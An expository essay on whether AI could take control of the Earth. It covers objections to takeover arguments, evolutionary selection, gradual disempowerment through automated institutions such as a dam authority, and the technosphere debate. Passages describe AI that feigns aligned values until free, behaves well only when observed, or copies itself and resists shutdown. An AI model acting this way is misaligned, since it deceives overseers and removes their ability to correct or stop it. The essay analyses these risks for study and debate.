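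Seizing power also takes effort and carries risk. Grace gives the example that ruling the universe might slightly help her find romance, but would take so much effort that she spends no time on it. The same holds for nearly every human goal. An AI system trying to raise Amazon's market share may likewise find that selling things works better than attacking humanity. One reply is that seizing power gets easier as a system becomes more capable. A system that could take over easily, by many routes, would need only a slight preference for doing so, while one that might well fail would have to weigh what people would do to it afterwards. The objection is therefore much stronger for the next few generations of AI than for a system far beyond human ability.

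Researchers also dispute how closely an AI's values have to match human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that leaving out a single human value, such as the dislike of boredom, could lead to a future that people would find worthless. Grace answers that modern systems learn from examples and seldom make that sort of mistake, just as programs that generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining error might be no larger than the differences between people. She makes an important exception for a system that understands what its trainers want and pretends to want it too until it is free to act. Success at generating faces is no evidence against that possibility, because a face generator gains nothing by performing well only during testing.

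Grace also questions how much intelligence helps in a struggle for power. Very roughly, people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and the high-IQ society Mensa is not a major force in the world. Defenders of the argument can reply that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace thinks the range of human ability is wide, at least in chess, where computers took from the 1950s to 1997 to go from amateur play to beating the world champion. Even so, comparing people, who all need sleep and can be in only one place at a time, does not tell us much about a system that runs as a million copies.

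Her last objection replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations have goals, can do far more than any individual, and pursue revenue in ways that do not match human welfare. The argument therefore seems to imply that they will destroy humanity or take the future from it, which most people do not expect. Carlsmith answers that a corporation remains limited by human abilities, and guided by human values, in ways that a company without people would not be. A board that ordered something monstrous would have to find employees willing to do it. In Alex Flint's terms, corporations have human building-blocks. This seems a good reply, but it changes what the argument depends on. If corporations are tolerable because they need human cooperation, then an AI system that still needs human workers is under some of the same restraint, however intelligent it is.

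Grace ends up considering existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Breeding, and going feral

Another argument that AI systems would take control relies on evolution. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, some variants survive and spread better than others, and new versions resemble the ones they came from. Natural selection usually favours selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies to produce selfish AI.

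Boudry and Friederich agree that the conditions hold but think they are too weak to support the conclusion, because dog breeding meets them as well. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they have favoured friendliness and obedience. AI developers can likewise keep the models that are helpful and discard those that are aggressive. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild, where most changes are small and random and features mainly pass from parent to offspring. Engineers design most changes with some idea of their effects, sometimes replace a whole design at once, and borrow freely from competitors. In the Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry summarises the work and concludes that AI systems are unlikely to become selfish even in a highly competitive race.

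The comparison with dogs also has weak points. Breeders can select only for traits they notice. Bulldog breeders wanted flat faces and unintentionally produced breathing problems as well. Similarly, an AI system that behaves well only when observed would pass every round of selection. Breeders also stay in charge partly because they are more intelligent than dogs, and Russell and Ngo expect people to lose that advantage over AI systems.

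The domestication argument also doesn't address instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside. A system bred to be helpful might still gather resources to help. Boudry dismisses that route to power as weak and speculative in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Friederich may disagree, since Boudry says in *The Selfish Machine*, a forum post about their paper, that his co-author is much more worried about AI risk than he is.

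Boudry and Friederich accept one part of Hendrycks's case. Domestic pigs that escape can breed in the wild, where nobody removes the aggressive ones. Similarly, if very intelligent AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, selection would favour those that were hardest to switch off, and Boudry and Friederich think this could gravely endanger human societies. In a 2026 paper that Quillette discusses, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do not. They warn that AI that can evolve might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, just as viruses and bacteria are dangerous without it. Boudry thinks the world is further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest. The disagreement is partly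 about whether AI systems can obtain computers and copy themselves for long without anyone's help, which can be observed.

### What dominant machines would do to the Earth

Most of this debate concerns power over people, with only passing mention of forests or oceans, but two books describe what would happen to the environment after AI systems took control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligent AI could kill humans without hating them. It would use energy and matter to build power plants, factories and computers, which would help build more of the same. If nothing else stopped this growth, the limit would be how much heat the Earth can shed, and the warming would kill people as a side effect.

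A rough calculation suggests that machines would have to use about 3,500 times as much energy as the technosphere does now to warm the Earth's surface from its average of about 15°C to 50°C. The technosphere uses 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is about a hundredth of the heat that human greenhouse gases trap. The planet absorbs around 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates about as much back to space. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a surface at 50°C would require (323/288)⁴, or 1.58, times as much outgoing heat. Machines would have to supply the extra 140 watts per square metre, which is about 70,000 terawatts over the whole globe, or nearly twelve doublings of present energy use. The true figure is probably lower, because warmer air holds more water vapour and so traps more heat. People would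 also be in serious trouble well before 50°C.

The scenario is therefore physically possible, but it needs enormous growth, and its timing depends on how quickly factories can build more factories. It also needs an energy source such as nuclear fusion, which adds heat that would not otherwise reach the surface. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so an AI that relied on them would cause damage mainly by covering land and shading out plants.

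The British scientist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In his book *Novacene*, Lovelock predicted that self-designing electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would soon replace humans as the most intelligent life. He thought they would regard people roughly as people regard plants. He also expected them to cool the planet. Powell reports in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that Lovelock believed neither humans nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures above about 50°C. Both would therefore want to prevent extreme warming, and the cyborgs might cover large areas with mirrors to reflect sunlight.

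A limit of 50°C is far too low for electronics. Manufacturers commonly rate industrial chips for surroundings of up to 85°C, and NASA engineers kept silicon carbide circuits running for 521 hours at about 460°C in a chamber that imitated the surface of Venus. Heat makes computing less efficient, but the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is proportional to absolute temperature, is only 12% higher at 50°C than at 15°C. For people in humid air, the limit is too high, because sweat stops evaporating and much lower temperatures can kill them.

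Lovelock's figure of 50°C is easier to defend as an average for the whole planet. Air at 50°C can hold about seven times as much water vapour as air at 15°C. On a world mostly covered by ocean, the extra vapour would cause further warming and corrode exposed metal, which would give machines some reason to stop the Earth from getting that hot. But they could also put their equipment in sealed buildings, or decide that the extra energy was worth the corrosion. Even if they held the average just below 50°C, most of the planet would be uninhabitable for people. The shared interest Lovelock describes protects humans only if similar temperatures suit machines and humans, and nothing about electronics implies that they do.

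A shared interest in temperature would not protect the rest of the biosphere either. Mirrors that reflected an extra 100 watts per square metre back to space would have to cover 4% of the Earth's surface, an area larger than Russia, to offset the 4 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases. They would block the light for anything living beneath them.

Lovelock thought the truce might be temporary. Powell reports that the cyborgs would need neither oxygen nor water and might eventually replace plants with silicon equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries. Oxygen would then fall to levels that people could not survive, and Lovelock thought organic life would probably die out. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon objects that such specific predictions depend on untested assumptions about how brains work and what consciousness is. The chemistry, at least, gives no reason to expect that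 machines would keep the oxygen, because oxygen corrodes many metals and equipment that does not burn fuel would last longer without it.

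## The view that control would be handed over step by step

People could also lose control to AI systems that never try to take it. A firm replaces its analysts, a ministry automates its permits and a water company lets software open the valves, each for an ordinary reason such as cost or speed. If enough organisations do this, people may eventually decide very little about the economy, the state or the land around them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and argued that it could permanently end human influence over the systems that society depends on.

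### Why economies and states serve people

They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly provide what people want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need human work and thought to function, which gives people leverage even when they aren't trying to use it. A company has to offer wages that workers will accept. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this leverage because no society has ever been without it.

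AI would weaken human control differently in the economy, the state and culture. Firms that delegate more work to AI can undercut those that delegate less, and they can add AI workers much faster than a country can raise and train new people. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and so less influence over what firms produce. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages starts to resemble an oil state, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue. In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to spread less. AI systems that write and select material for one another would remove that limit.

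Some incentives already work against people, and AI may follow them more effectively. A fishing company can profit for years by catching fish faster than they breed, and better software for finding shoals would help it do so.

Losing human control in one domain also makes losing it in others more likely. The owners of automated industries can use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation. People who keep hearing that human officials are slow and careless may see little need to object to such laws. If they do object, a government that no longer needs their labour has less reason to listen.

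Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, although they may live better than they do now. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people direct falls from 90% to 20%. Their own spending would more than double, but they would not direct the other 80%, or most of what happens to land and water. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for farmland and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to survive. No agent intends this harm or causes it alone, so much of the remedy would lie in how society adopts AI and provides for people, rather than in the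 design of any one model.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways people might lose power. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise would not. Under incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter and friends. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales was writing about AI systems that actively seize power, and he set aside the case where life becomes too complex for people to steer. His terms still apply to a gradual handover, and he notes that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to.

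Disenfranchisement fits environmental decisions best. People in a valley may be well fed and receive no orders from machines, yet have no say in whether the river floods the meadows each spring. Incapacitation could follow, because anyone who changes land and water also changes what later generations can do there, a point Bales takes from the sociologist Heinrich Popitz. Domination fits least well, since a machine can redirect a river without giving anyone orders.

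### A river authority automates its gates

A public authority that runs a dam above a farming valley might have to protect a town from floods, sell hydroelectric power, supply irrigation and leave enough water for fish. It could begin by buying AI forecasts of how much water will flow into the reservoir. Its engineers would still decide how far to open the gates, and they could check each forecast against the river gauge a day or two later. If the forecasts were inaccurate, the authority could cancel the subscription and go back to its older river model.

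A year later, the authority buys recommendations as well. The software proposes a release every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. An engineer needs about 20 minutes to check one against the older model, so an engineer checking proposals around the clock could get through only 72 a day. In practice, the engineers check the large releases and approve the rest unchecked.

The authority then changes the procedure so that each recommendation takes effect after ten minutes unless an engineer objects. Suppose the software makes one bad recommendation in every 200, and the engineers object to ten of those 200. Even if they always catch the bad one, nine of their ten objections are mistaken. A manager who looks at this record will reasonably ask for fewer objections, although the one bad release could flood the town. After a few quiet years, the authority stops maintaining the older model, and the engineers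 who understood it retire.

At this point people can no longer check the decisions. The duty engineer still has a button that stops a release, but has no independent estimate of what the release should be. The river gauge still works, but it reveals a serious mistake only once the water is rising. Chin and colleagues list late signals like this among the ways the sensing part of a control loop can fail.

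Finally, the authority lets the software run the gates automatically, adjusting them every minute to rainfall and power prices. For a while it can still return to manual operation by rehiring some retired engineers and accepting lower revenue. But other people come to depend on the software. Farmers plan irrigation around its schedule, and power traders sell the dam's output in advance. The town council lets builders put houses on land that used to flood, because the software has kept it dry for ten years. Human operators could not hold the river so steadily, so taking over the gates would now mean flooding those houses or buying out their owners. The board still has the legal right to switch the software off, but in practice it can no longer do so, and it would be hard to say in which year that became true.

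Schön and colleagues include this path dependence, in which earlier choices constrain later ones, among the mechanisms that spread AI's environmental harms. They also list the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the results. In the valley, that might be knowledge of which fields flooded before the dam used software.

The authority's dependence on people had helped the fish, for example. Every April, a local angler phoned the former gate operator to say that the fish were moving upstream, and the operator let extra water through, although the operating rules didn't mention this. The software minimises the combined cost of flood damage, lost power revenue and missed irrigation, so the April surge stops. The board could add fish to the objective, but only if somebody notices the problem and can explain it in terms the software can use. Chin and colleagues describe control as always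 relative to somebody. In this case, the power company may have everything it wants from the river while the anglers have lost their only way of influencing it.

### Evidence from 1.5 million chats

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large study of how AI use affects people's power over their own choices, looked at individuals rather than institutions. Sharma, McCain and two colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

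They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one of their examples, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince the resident that the forest is degraded scrubland, or press the view that jobs always matter more than nature. Or the resident might be short of time and ask it to draft a public comment, which then fails to say what the resident thinks.

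Sharma and colleagues used a small Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger Claude model to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the reported rates may be slightly low.

Severe risks were rare, and the most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe risks to people's value judgements and actions were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

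Evidence of actual harm was scarcer. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or filed documents because of them. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretting it. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because they could see only one conversation at a time and people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

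Two further findings are more directly relevant to a gradual handover. The share of user-rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause could be a change in who was giving feedback, though Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know. Users also gave these riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training chatbots to earn such ratings may therefore encourage people to hand over judgement without anyone intending it.

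None of this measures whether an institution can still overrule its software. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want with satellite navigation. The river engineers' position is different because they lost the skill they needed to judge the software.

Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working without AI before AI systems compete with people on their own. If those teams' work reflects the people's values less well, important decisions could drift away from what people want even while every team still includes a person.

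### Weather forecasts, batteries and cat traps

Several organisations already use automated systems to predict or change the environment, and give them different amounts of control. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began routinely running an AI forecasting model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model was trained on decades of weather data and needs far less computing power to produce a forecast. It still starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which the physics-based system helps produce from observations.

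The Centre's member states set its overall goal, and its scientists turn that goal into a measure of error for the model to minimise. The Centre can withdraw the model, and forecasters can compare its forecast with the physics-based one the same day and with the actual weather soon afterwards. This arrangement resembles the river authority's first year. People would lose an important check if weather services dropped the physics-based models to save money.

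Power grids have gone further, because their software acts as well as predicts. At the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a large battery in South Australia, Tesla's Autobidder software uses machine learning, among other methods, to decide when to offer power to the market. The market operator's software chooses among the offers every five minutes. Hornsdale's owner, the energy company Neoen, sets the commercial goal and could return to human traders. The market operator can order changes in output if the grid is in danger.

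Checking such a system can take longer than stopping it. In 2022 an Australian court fined the company that runs the battery A$900,000 because for about four months in 2019 it had offered backup services that it could not fully provide. The case concerned the battery's physical response, not the quality of its bids. The market operator discovered the problem only after a coal-fired plant in Queensland failed that October and the battery delivered less than promised. A fault in the river authority's software might likewise go unnoticed until a flood.

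Some devices kill invasive animals without a person approving each kill. The Felixer, an Australian device for controlling feral cats and foxes, uses laser sensors to recognise its targets by their shape and movement. It squirts poisonous gel onto their fur, which they swallow when they groom themselves. Land managers choose which species to target and where to put the devices, and regulators decide who may use the poison. Operators can switch a Felixer off, or set it to take photographs without firing to test how well it identifies animals. The photographs also let people find mistakes later, but nobody can undo a shot at a protected species.

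All three systems have human owners who could stop them tomorrow without losing much. If the owners stood to lose more and more by stopping them, that would be evidence for a gradual handover. This could happen, for example, if conservation agencies dismissed their trappers, or if grids came to depend on trading too fast for people to take over.

### Whether people could take control back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. He points out that the feedback loops in Kulveit and colleagues' account all make the problem worse. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse course. They may react long before the technology has its full effect, because people act on what they believe. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, their withdrawals can make it fail. Similarly,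 a rumour, true or not, that the dam's software favours the power company could bring angry residents to the next board meeting.

This is a good objection to any claim that the handover is inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues propose countermeasures, including measuring and strengthening people's remaining influence, so they evidently think people can act. Jedlička's own list of neglected social mechanisms includes some that would make a handover harder to reverse, such as lock-in and people's attachment to AI. Resistance is also likely to work best while institutions still need the people who resist. For example, a dam's gate operators can go on strike, but once the gates are automated, residents can only vote, sue, protest or sabotage the dam.

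Revoking the software is harder when many parties have to do it together. A country may hesitate to slow down its automated industries if its rivals will not. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, leaves open whether such coordination problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent. Its example is local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. Better diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make binding threats first, and a government with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated agreement for fear of eventually losing power under it.

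Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not be enough to keep people in power. This answers another objection, that owners will go on setting the goals because the machines belong to them. An owner who can't follow what an AI manager is doing has to rely on the manager's own reports. The river authority's board, for example, might choose among three plans each year without knowing that a fourth was possible. Bales adds that power can also work by changing what people want, in which case the owners would sincerely choose the goals that the system had led them to prefer. Even if owners do keep control, most people don't own large AI systems, and the anglers would be no better off if shareholders, rather than software, had decided to stop the April surge.

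Competition might also reward organisations that keep their AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, cite self-driving cars as evidence. Uber sold its self-driving division after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after a serious accident, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. This supports their claim that unsafe automation can be bad for business, but it is weaker evidence that competition keeps people in charge, because Waymo's cars carry passengers with no driver. Customers and regulators rewarded reliability, and would presumably also reward a dam that ran reliably without engineers.

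Kulveit and colleagues reply that once AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people closely involved will lose to firms that don't. They think laws requiring human oversight would mainly delay this, since complying costs more as AI improves. Competitive pressure varies between organisations. A farm or fishing company that insisted on slower human decisions might go bankrupt. A river authority has no competitor on its river, so a law requiring it to keep a second model and enough engineers to run the dam by hand would cost it little more than the engineers' salaries.

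## The view that nobody controls the planet now

Peter Haff, a physicist and emeritus professor of geology at Duke University, doubts that anyone can decide how technological systems work at the largest scale. A law that keeps engineers at a dam assumes that a government can still make such decisions for large systems. In his published conversation with Hörl, Haff grants that people control technology locally, but he compares them to molecules carried along by a wave.

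### Six rules for the parts of a large system

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, argues that the technosphere, the linked network of people and their technology, escaped human control when separate technologies joined into one global system without anyone planning it. His reasoning starts from size. Other people, cars and phones are on roughly the same scale as a person, transistors and blood cells are much smaller, and cities and oceans are much larger. Things interact directly only with things of roughly their own size, and their influence reaches further up or down through a chain of intermediaries. From this, and from what any organised system needs in order to last, he derives six rules:

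- Inaccessibility: a large system cannot directly affect its small parts. An insurance company reaches a customer through a letter or a salesman.
- Impotence: most people cannot significantly change how a large system behaves. A tax office that changed its policy after every complaint would soon stop working.
- Control: a person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than the person has.
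- Reciprocity: people can deal directly only with systems of their own size.
- Performance: most people must do at least some things that keep the technosphere running, such as holding a job or paying taxes.
- Provision: the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and do that work.

Haff says only four of these are logically independent, because reciprocity implies inaccessibility and impotence. He also describes them as less exact than laws of physics. They limit what a system can do but don't predict its behavior. They offer a plausible reason why people might feel more in control than they are. For example, a householder deals with an electricity bill and a repair crew, but never with the whole grid.

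Haff allows some exceptions to the rule of impotence. One is a local failure that spreads, as in 2003, when power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree and 50 million people eventually lost electricity. Presidents and chief executives also have large effects, though Haff thinks a successful leader mainly helps the system do what it needs to do to survive. Opponents such as Gandhi and Mandela can succeed when pressure on the whole society, like widespread repression, has linked people closely enough for one person's actions to spread. Haff suggests that the stress of climate change might link people similarly and start to make the technosphere limit itself.

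The last two rules explain why people cannot stop relying on technological systems. The world had perhaps 10 million people before technology spread and 7.2 billion in 2014, so Haff estimates that about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to these systems. A few people can live as hermits, but billions could not eat without fertiliser, farm machinery and long-distance transport.

In his 2023 handbook chapter, Haff adds a rule of agency, according to which every system has the intrinsic purpose of surviving, although it need not be conscious or intend anything. Under the revised rule of performance, a system's parts act to support this purpose. Under the rule of provision, the system makes sure they do by enabling, compelling, constraining or rewarding them. In 2014 the rule of provision mostly described what people receive from the technosphere, and the newer version puts more weight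 on how the technosphere keeps them working.

The rule of agency is the hardest to accept. Haff argued in 2014 that a long-lived system must reliably find energy, since otherwise it would have run down and would not exist today. This explains why the systems around us have kept running, but it doesn't show that any of them acts in order to keep running. A hurricane draws energy from warm seawater for days, but it would be odd to call its survival a purpose. Even if the technosphere had such a purpose, it would not be in control as Chin and colleagues define it, because it could not choose a different purpose. If Haff is right that people don't control the planet either, then nobody controls it now.

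### The argument from complexity

Haff's main argument for autonomy uses Ashby's law of requisite variety, which requires a controller to have enough different responses. A captain can command a warship because its designers suppressed most of its unwanted behaviour and supplied a simple set of controls. Nobody designed the technosphere, so it has no bridge for a captain to stand on. Put together with the 2023 chapter, the argument runs:

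1. If N different disturbances can upset a system and its controller has M effective responses, M must be at least as large as N.
2. The technosphere has kept running worldwide for years, although people do not understand its underlying dynamics.
3. It therefore probably has more modes of behaviour than its supposed controllers know about or can regulate.
4. So it is effectively autonomous, meaning largely beyond human control.

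The first step is stricter than Ashby's law. Ashby considered a controller with R responses to D disturbances, where different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response is the same. Even the best controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and four responses, at least three outcomes remain possible. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs 12 responses, as Haff's condition requires, but four may be enough if any of three outcomes is acceptable. A controller can also ignore whatever doesn't affect the goal, as a driver ignores most of what happens inside the engine. It might therefore be possible to keep one gas below a limit, even though keeping the whole technosphere in one exact state would be hopeless.

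The inference from the second step to the third is also doubtful. People brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive, yet they decided what to brew and changed the recipe when a batch went wrong. People can therefore control a process they don't fully understand, though ignorance makes it harder. The technosphere may also keep running partly because millions of people regulate their own parts of it.

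Haff (2018), in *3.2 Technosphere Now*, gives a better reason for the third step. Nobody can list in advance all the states that the technosphere might occupy, so its behaviour is unpredictable even statistically, except over short periods. But then nobody can count N either, and comparing it with M becomes a guess. New technologies bring disturbances that no one has prepared for, and people also invent new responses. Which of the two grows faster probably differs from problem to problem.

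Haff's rule of control also concerns a single human, so it doesn't by itself show that no group has control. If two people can each choose independently among ten responses, they have 100 combinations between them, so a group can have far more variety than any member. But the group loses much of this advantage in organising itself, because its members must agree on one response and keep to it, which can take a worldwide body years. Haff may therefore be right that no group has control.

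Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Haff counts governments, bureaucracies and campaigning organisations as parts of the technosphere, so when a government closes a factory, the technosphere has changed itself. But a part of a system can still steer it. One of Haff's own examples of a part that leads its system is a building's thermostat.

### The reply that people act together

In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) call Haff's position extreme. They agree that existing technology limits what people can do. For example, the owners of fossil-fuel plants want to recover their investment, and a fast change to renewable energy would make those plants worthless. But they think Haff is wrong to compare one person with the whole technosphere, because individuals influence states and other institutions, which direct large technologies such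 as the energy system.

They call this second kind of influence "macro-agency". It arises from the actions of many individuals and involves no separate collective will. Past decisions and an institution's own rules restrict it in ways that do not apply to a person. Their two examples of societies abandoning a large technology are the worldwide ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and Germany's exit from nuclear power, completed in 2023.

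Donges and colleagues think that technology and society evolve together. Technologies made the first cities possible, and maintaining those technologies then shaped how the cities were organised. Their most serious criticism of Haff's theory is that it leaves out how people think about their situation and act on their conclusions. Jedlička makes a similar objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment.

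Donges and colleagues propose to study whether decisions at one level alter what happens at the largest scale, using computer models in which people, institutions, machines and ecosystems form a network whose links change over time. They do not run such a model in the paper, but they discuss an older one that gives Haff some support. World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, contains no planner choosing the best path for society, yet they report that it matches the technosphere's actual consumption and waste since the early 1970s remarkably well.

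They also argue that if Haff were right, efforts to reach the United Nations' sustainable development goals would be futile. That is a reason to hope he is wrong, not evidence that he is. Haff answered in 2023 that studying physical necessity shows which humanitarian goals are achievable. In *Interlude on Semiotics*, an exchange of emails from 2018, he says that Donges and colleagues confuse people's goals for the technosphere with the technosphere's own goals, which he calls the most common conceptual error in the subject. He is also fairly sure that no humans will control either the biosphere or the technosphere in the near future, because both are too complex.

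His distinction is useful, since world leaders can want lower emissions for decades without getting them. But it doesn't account for CFCs, where people changed what the technosphere did, whatever goals one attributes to it.

### The ozone layer and fossil carbon

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since joined it. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. In a 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world,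 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. American government scientists ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, but the weather affects its size so much that a single year is weak evidence of recovery.

The protocol has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned gases, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

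The protection of the ozone layer looks like control as Chin and colleagues define it. Governments chose a goal, scientists measured the gases that damage the layer, and countries could respond by tightening or enforcing the limits on them. Chemical companies had goals of their own, but they could make money by selling substitutes. No individual could have achieved this, but a group did, which is good evidence against the claim that no group controls any planetary system.

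Haff could accept all of this. Replacing one refrigerant with another did not affect the world's energy supply. In 2014 he used "autonomous" to mean that the technosphere resists attempts to compromise its function, while allowing that people can influence it. This definition makes a much weaker claim than that people cannot control the technosphere.

Fossil carbon fits his account better. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) projected emissions of 38.1 billion tonnes for that year, up from about 23 billion in 1990. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026. It calls this a 0.4% fall, which implies that researchers have since raised the 2025 figure. Part of the fall comes from solar and wind power, but part comes from a drop in oil emissions that CSIRO thinks is probably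 a short-term response to the energy shock from the Iran conflict. Total emissions, which include land-use changes such as deforestation, would still rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

Collective action seems to have had some effect. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) lists Australia, Germany and New Zealand among the countries whose fossil emissions fell over the previous decade while their economies grew. According to UNN's *Global CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tons*, the world's total emissions grew by 0.3% a year in the last decade, down from 1.9% a year in the decade before. But carbon dioxide accumulates, so even flat emissions keep warming the planet. According to UNN, people can emit another 170 billion tonnes before exhausting the budget for 1.5°C of warming, which would take about four years at the 2025 rate.

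Ashby's law helps explain why efforts to control CFCs and fossil fuels turned out so differently. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and most users cared only that their refrigerators stayed cold. Fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and people burn them in more than a billion vehicles as well as in power plants, furnaces and homes. Controlling fossil fuels therefore takes many more kinds of response, and many of the people who need to cooperate would lose money by doing so.

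It is harder to say whether people cannot control carbon emissions or only have not done so yet. Even eliminating those emissions would not refute Haff, because the technosphere could run on sunlight and wind. He holds that human well-being requires energy use to keep growing, but that no system can sustain such growth indefinitely. A long, deliberate reduction in the world's total energy use would test his theory better, but no global institution has attempted one.

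Turner (2024), in *Forms of Agency in the Earth System*, reports two objections from social scientists that apply to this view. The first is that people who believe the technosphere runs itself can excuse themselves from responsibility for what it does. The second is that a relatively small part of humanity has burned a large share of the fossil fuel, so "people" is too broad a description of who is failing to act. A country that emits very little has never had much control over total emissions, whatever the largest emitters could achieve together. Turner, an environmental scientist at Oregon State University, thinks that humanity as a whole is only beginning to acquire agency over the Earth system, and that so far it has been better at causing global changes than at reversing them.

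### What machines could take or gain

If Haff is right, machines could come to have a larger footprint than humans, or gain a kind of control that humans never had, but they could not take planetary control from humans, because humans don't have it. The ozone layer complicates this view, because people seem to control how much CFC they release. An AI system that prevented governments from enforcing the Montreal Protocol would take control from people, while one that held the global temperature at a level it chose would gain control that nobody has had. People can also lose the local control that Haff says they have, for instance over a dam or a power grid.

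Machines gaining a certain kind of control could be harmful even if humans never had it. Nobody sets the climate now, and people can at least try to influence it. They might have less chance of changing a temperature that a capable system was maintaining against their efforts.

Turner expects the rapid spread of AI through the technosphere to strengthen its tendency towards autonomy. He doesn't explain how in that essay, but one possible way follows from Ashby's law. AI systems that trade, design products and respond to one another add new behaviours to the technosphere, some of them too fast for a person to follow. AI also gives controllers more possible responses. *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude* (Turner, 2025) describes AI balancing power grids with many small solar and wind suppliers, and detecting deforestation in satellite data. Turner thinks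 such tools could help people manage the technosphere, but he warns that the world is dangerously short of institutions for global decisions. AI could therefore increase disturbances everywhere while adding responses mainly where an institution exists to use them. The technosphere would then become more autonomous at the global scale, as Turner expects, even if individual grids and forests came under better control.

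AI also changes what Haff's last two rules imply, because the technosphere has to provide for people only while it needs their work. Haff warned in 2023 that its side effects might eventually outpace people's biological ability to adjust, and that the technosphere would then collapse. If machines did the work, the technosphere might keep running under conditions that people could not tolerate. The rule of provision would then require it to supply the machines with electricity and spare parts, but no longer to supply people with food.

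## How to measure who shapes the planet

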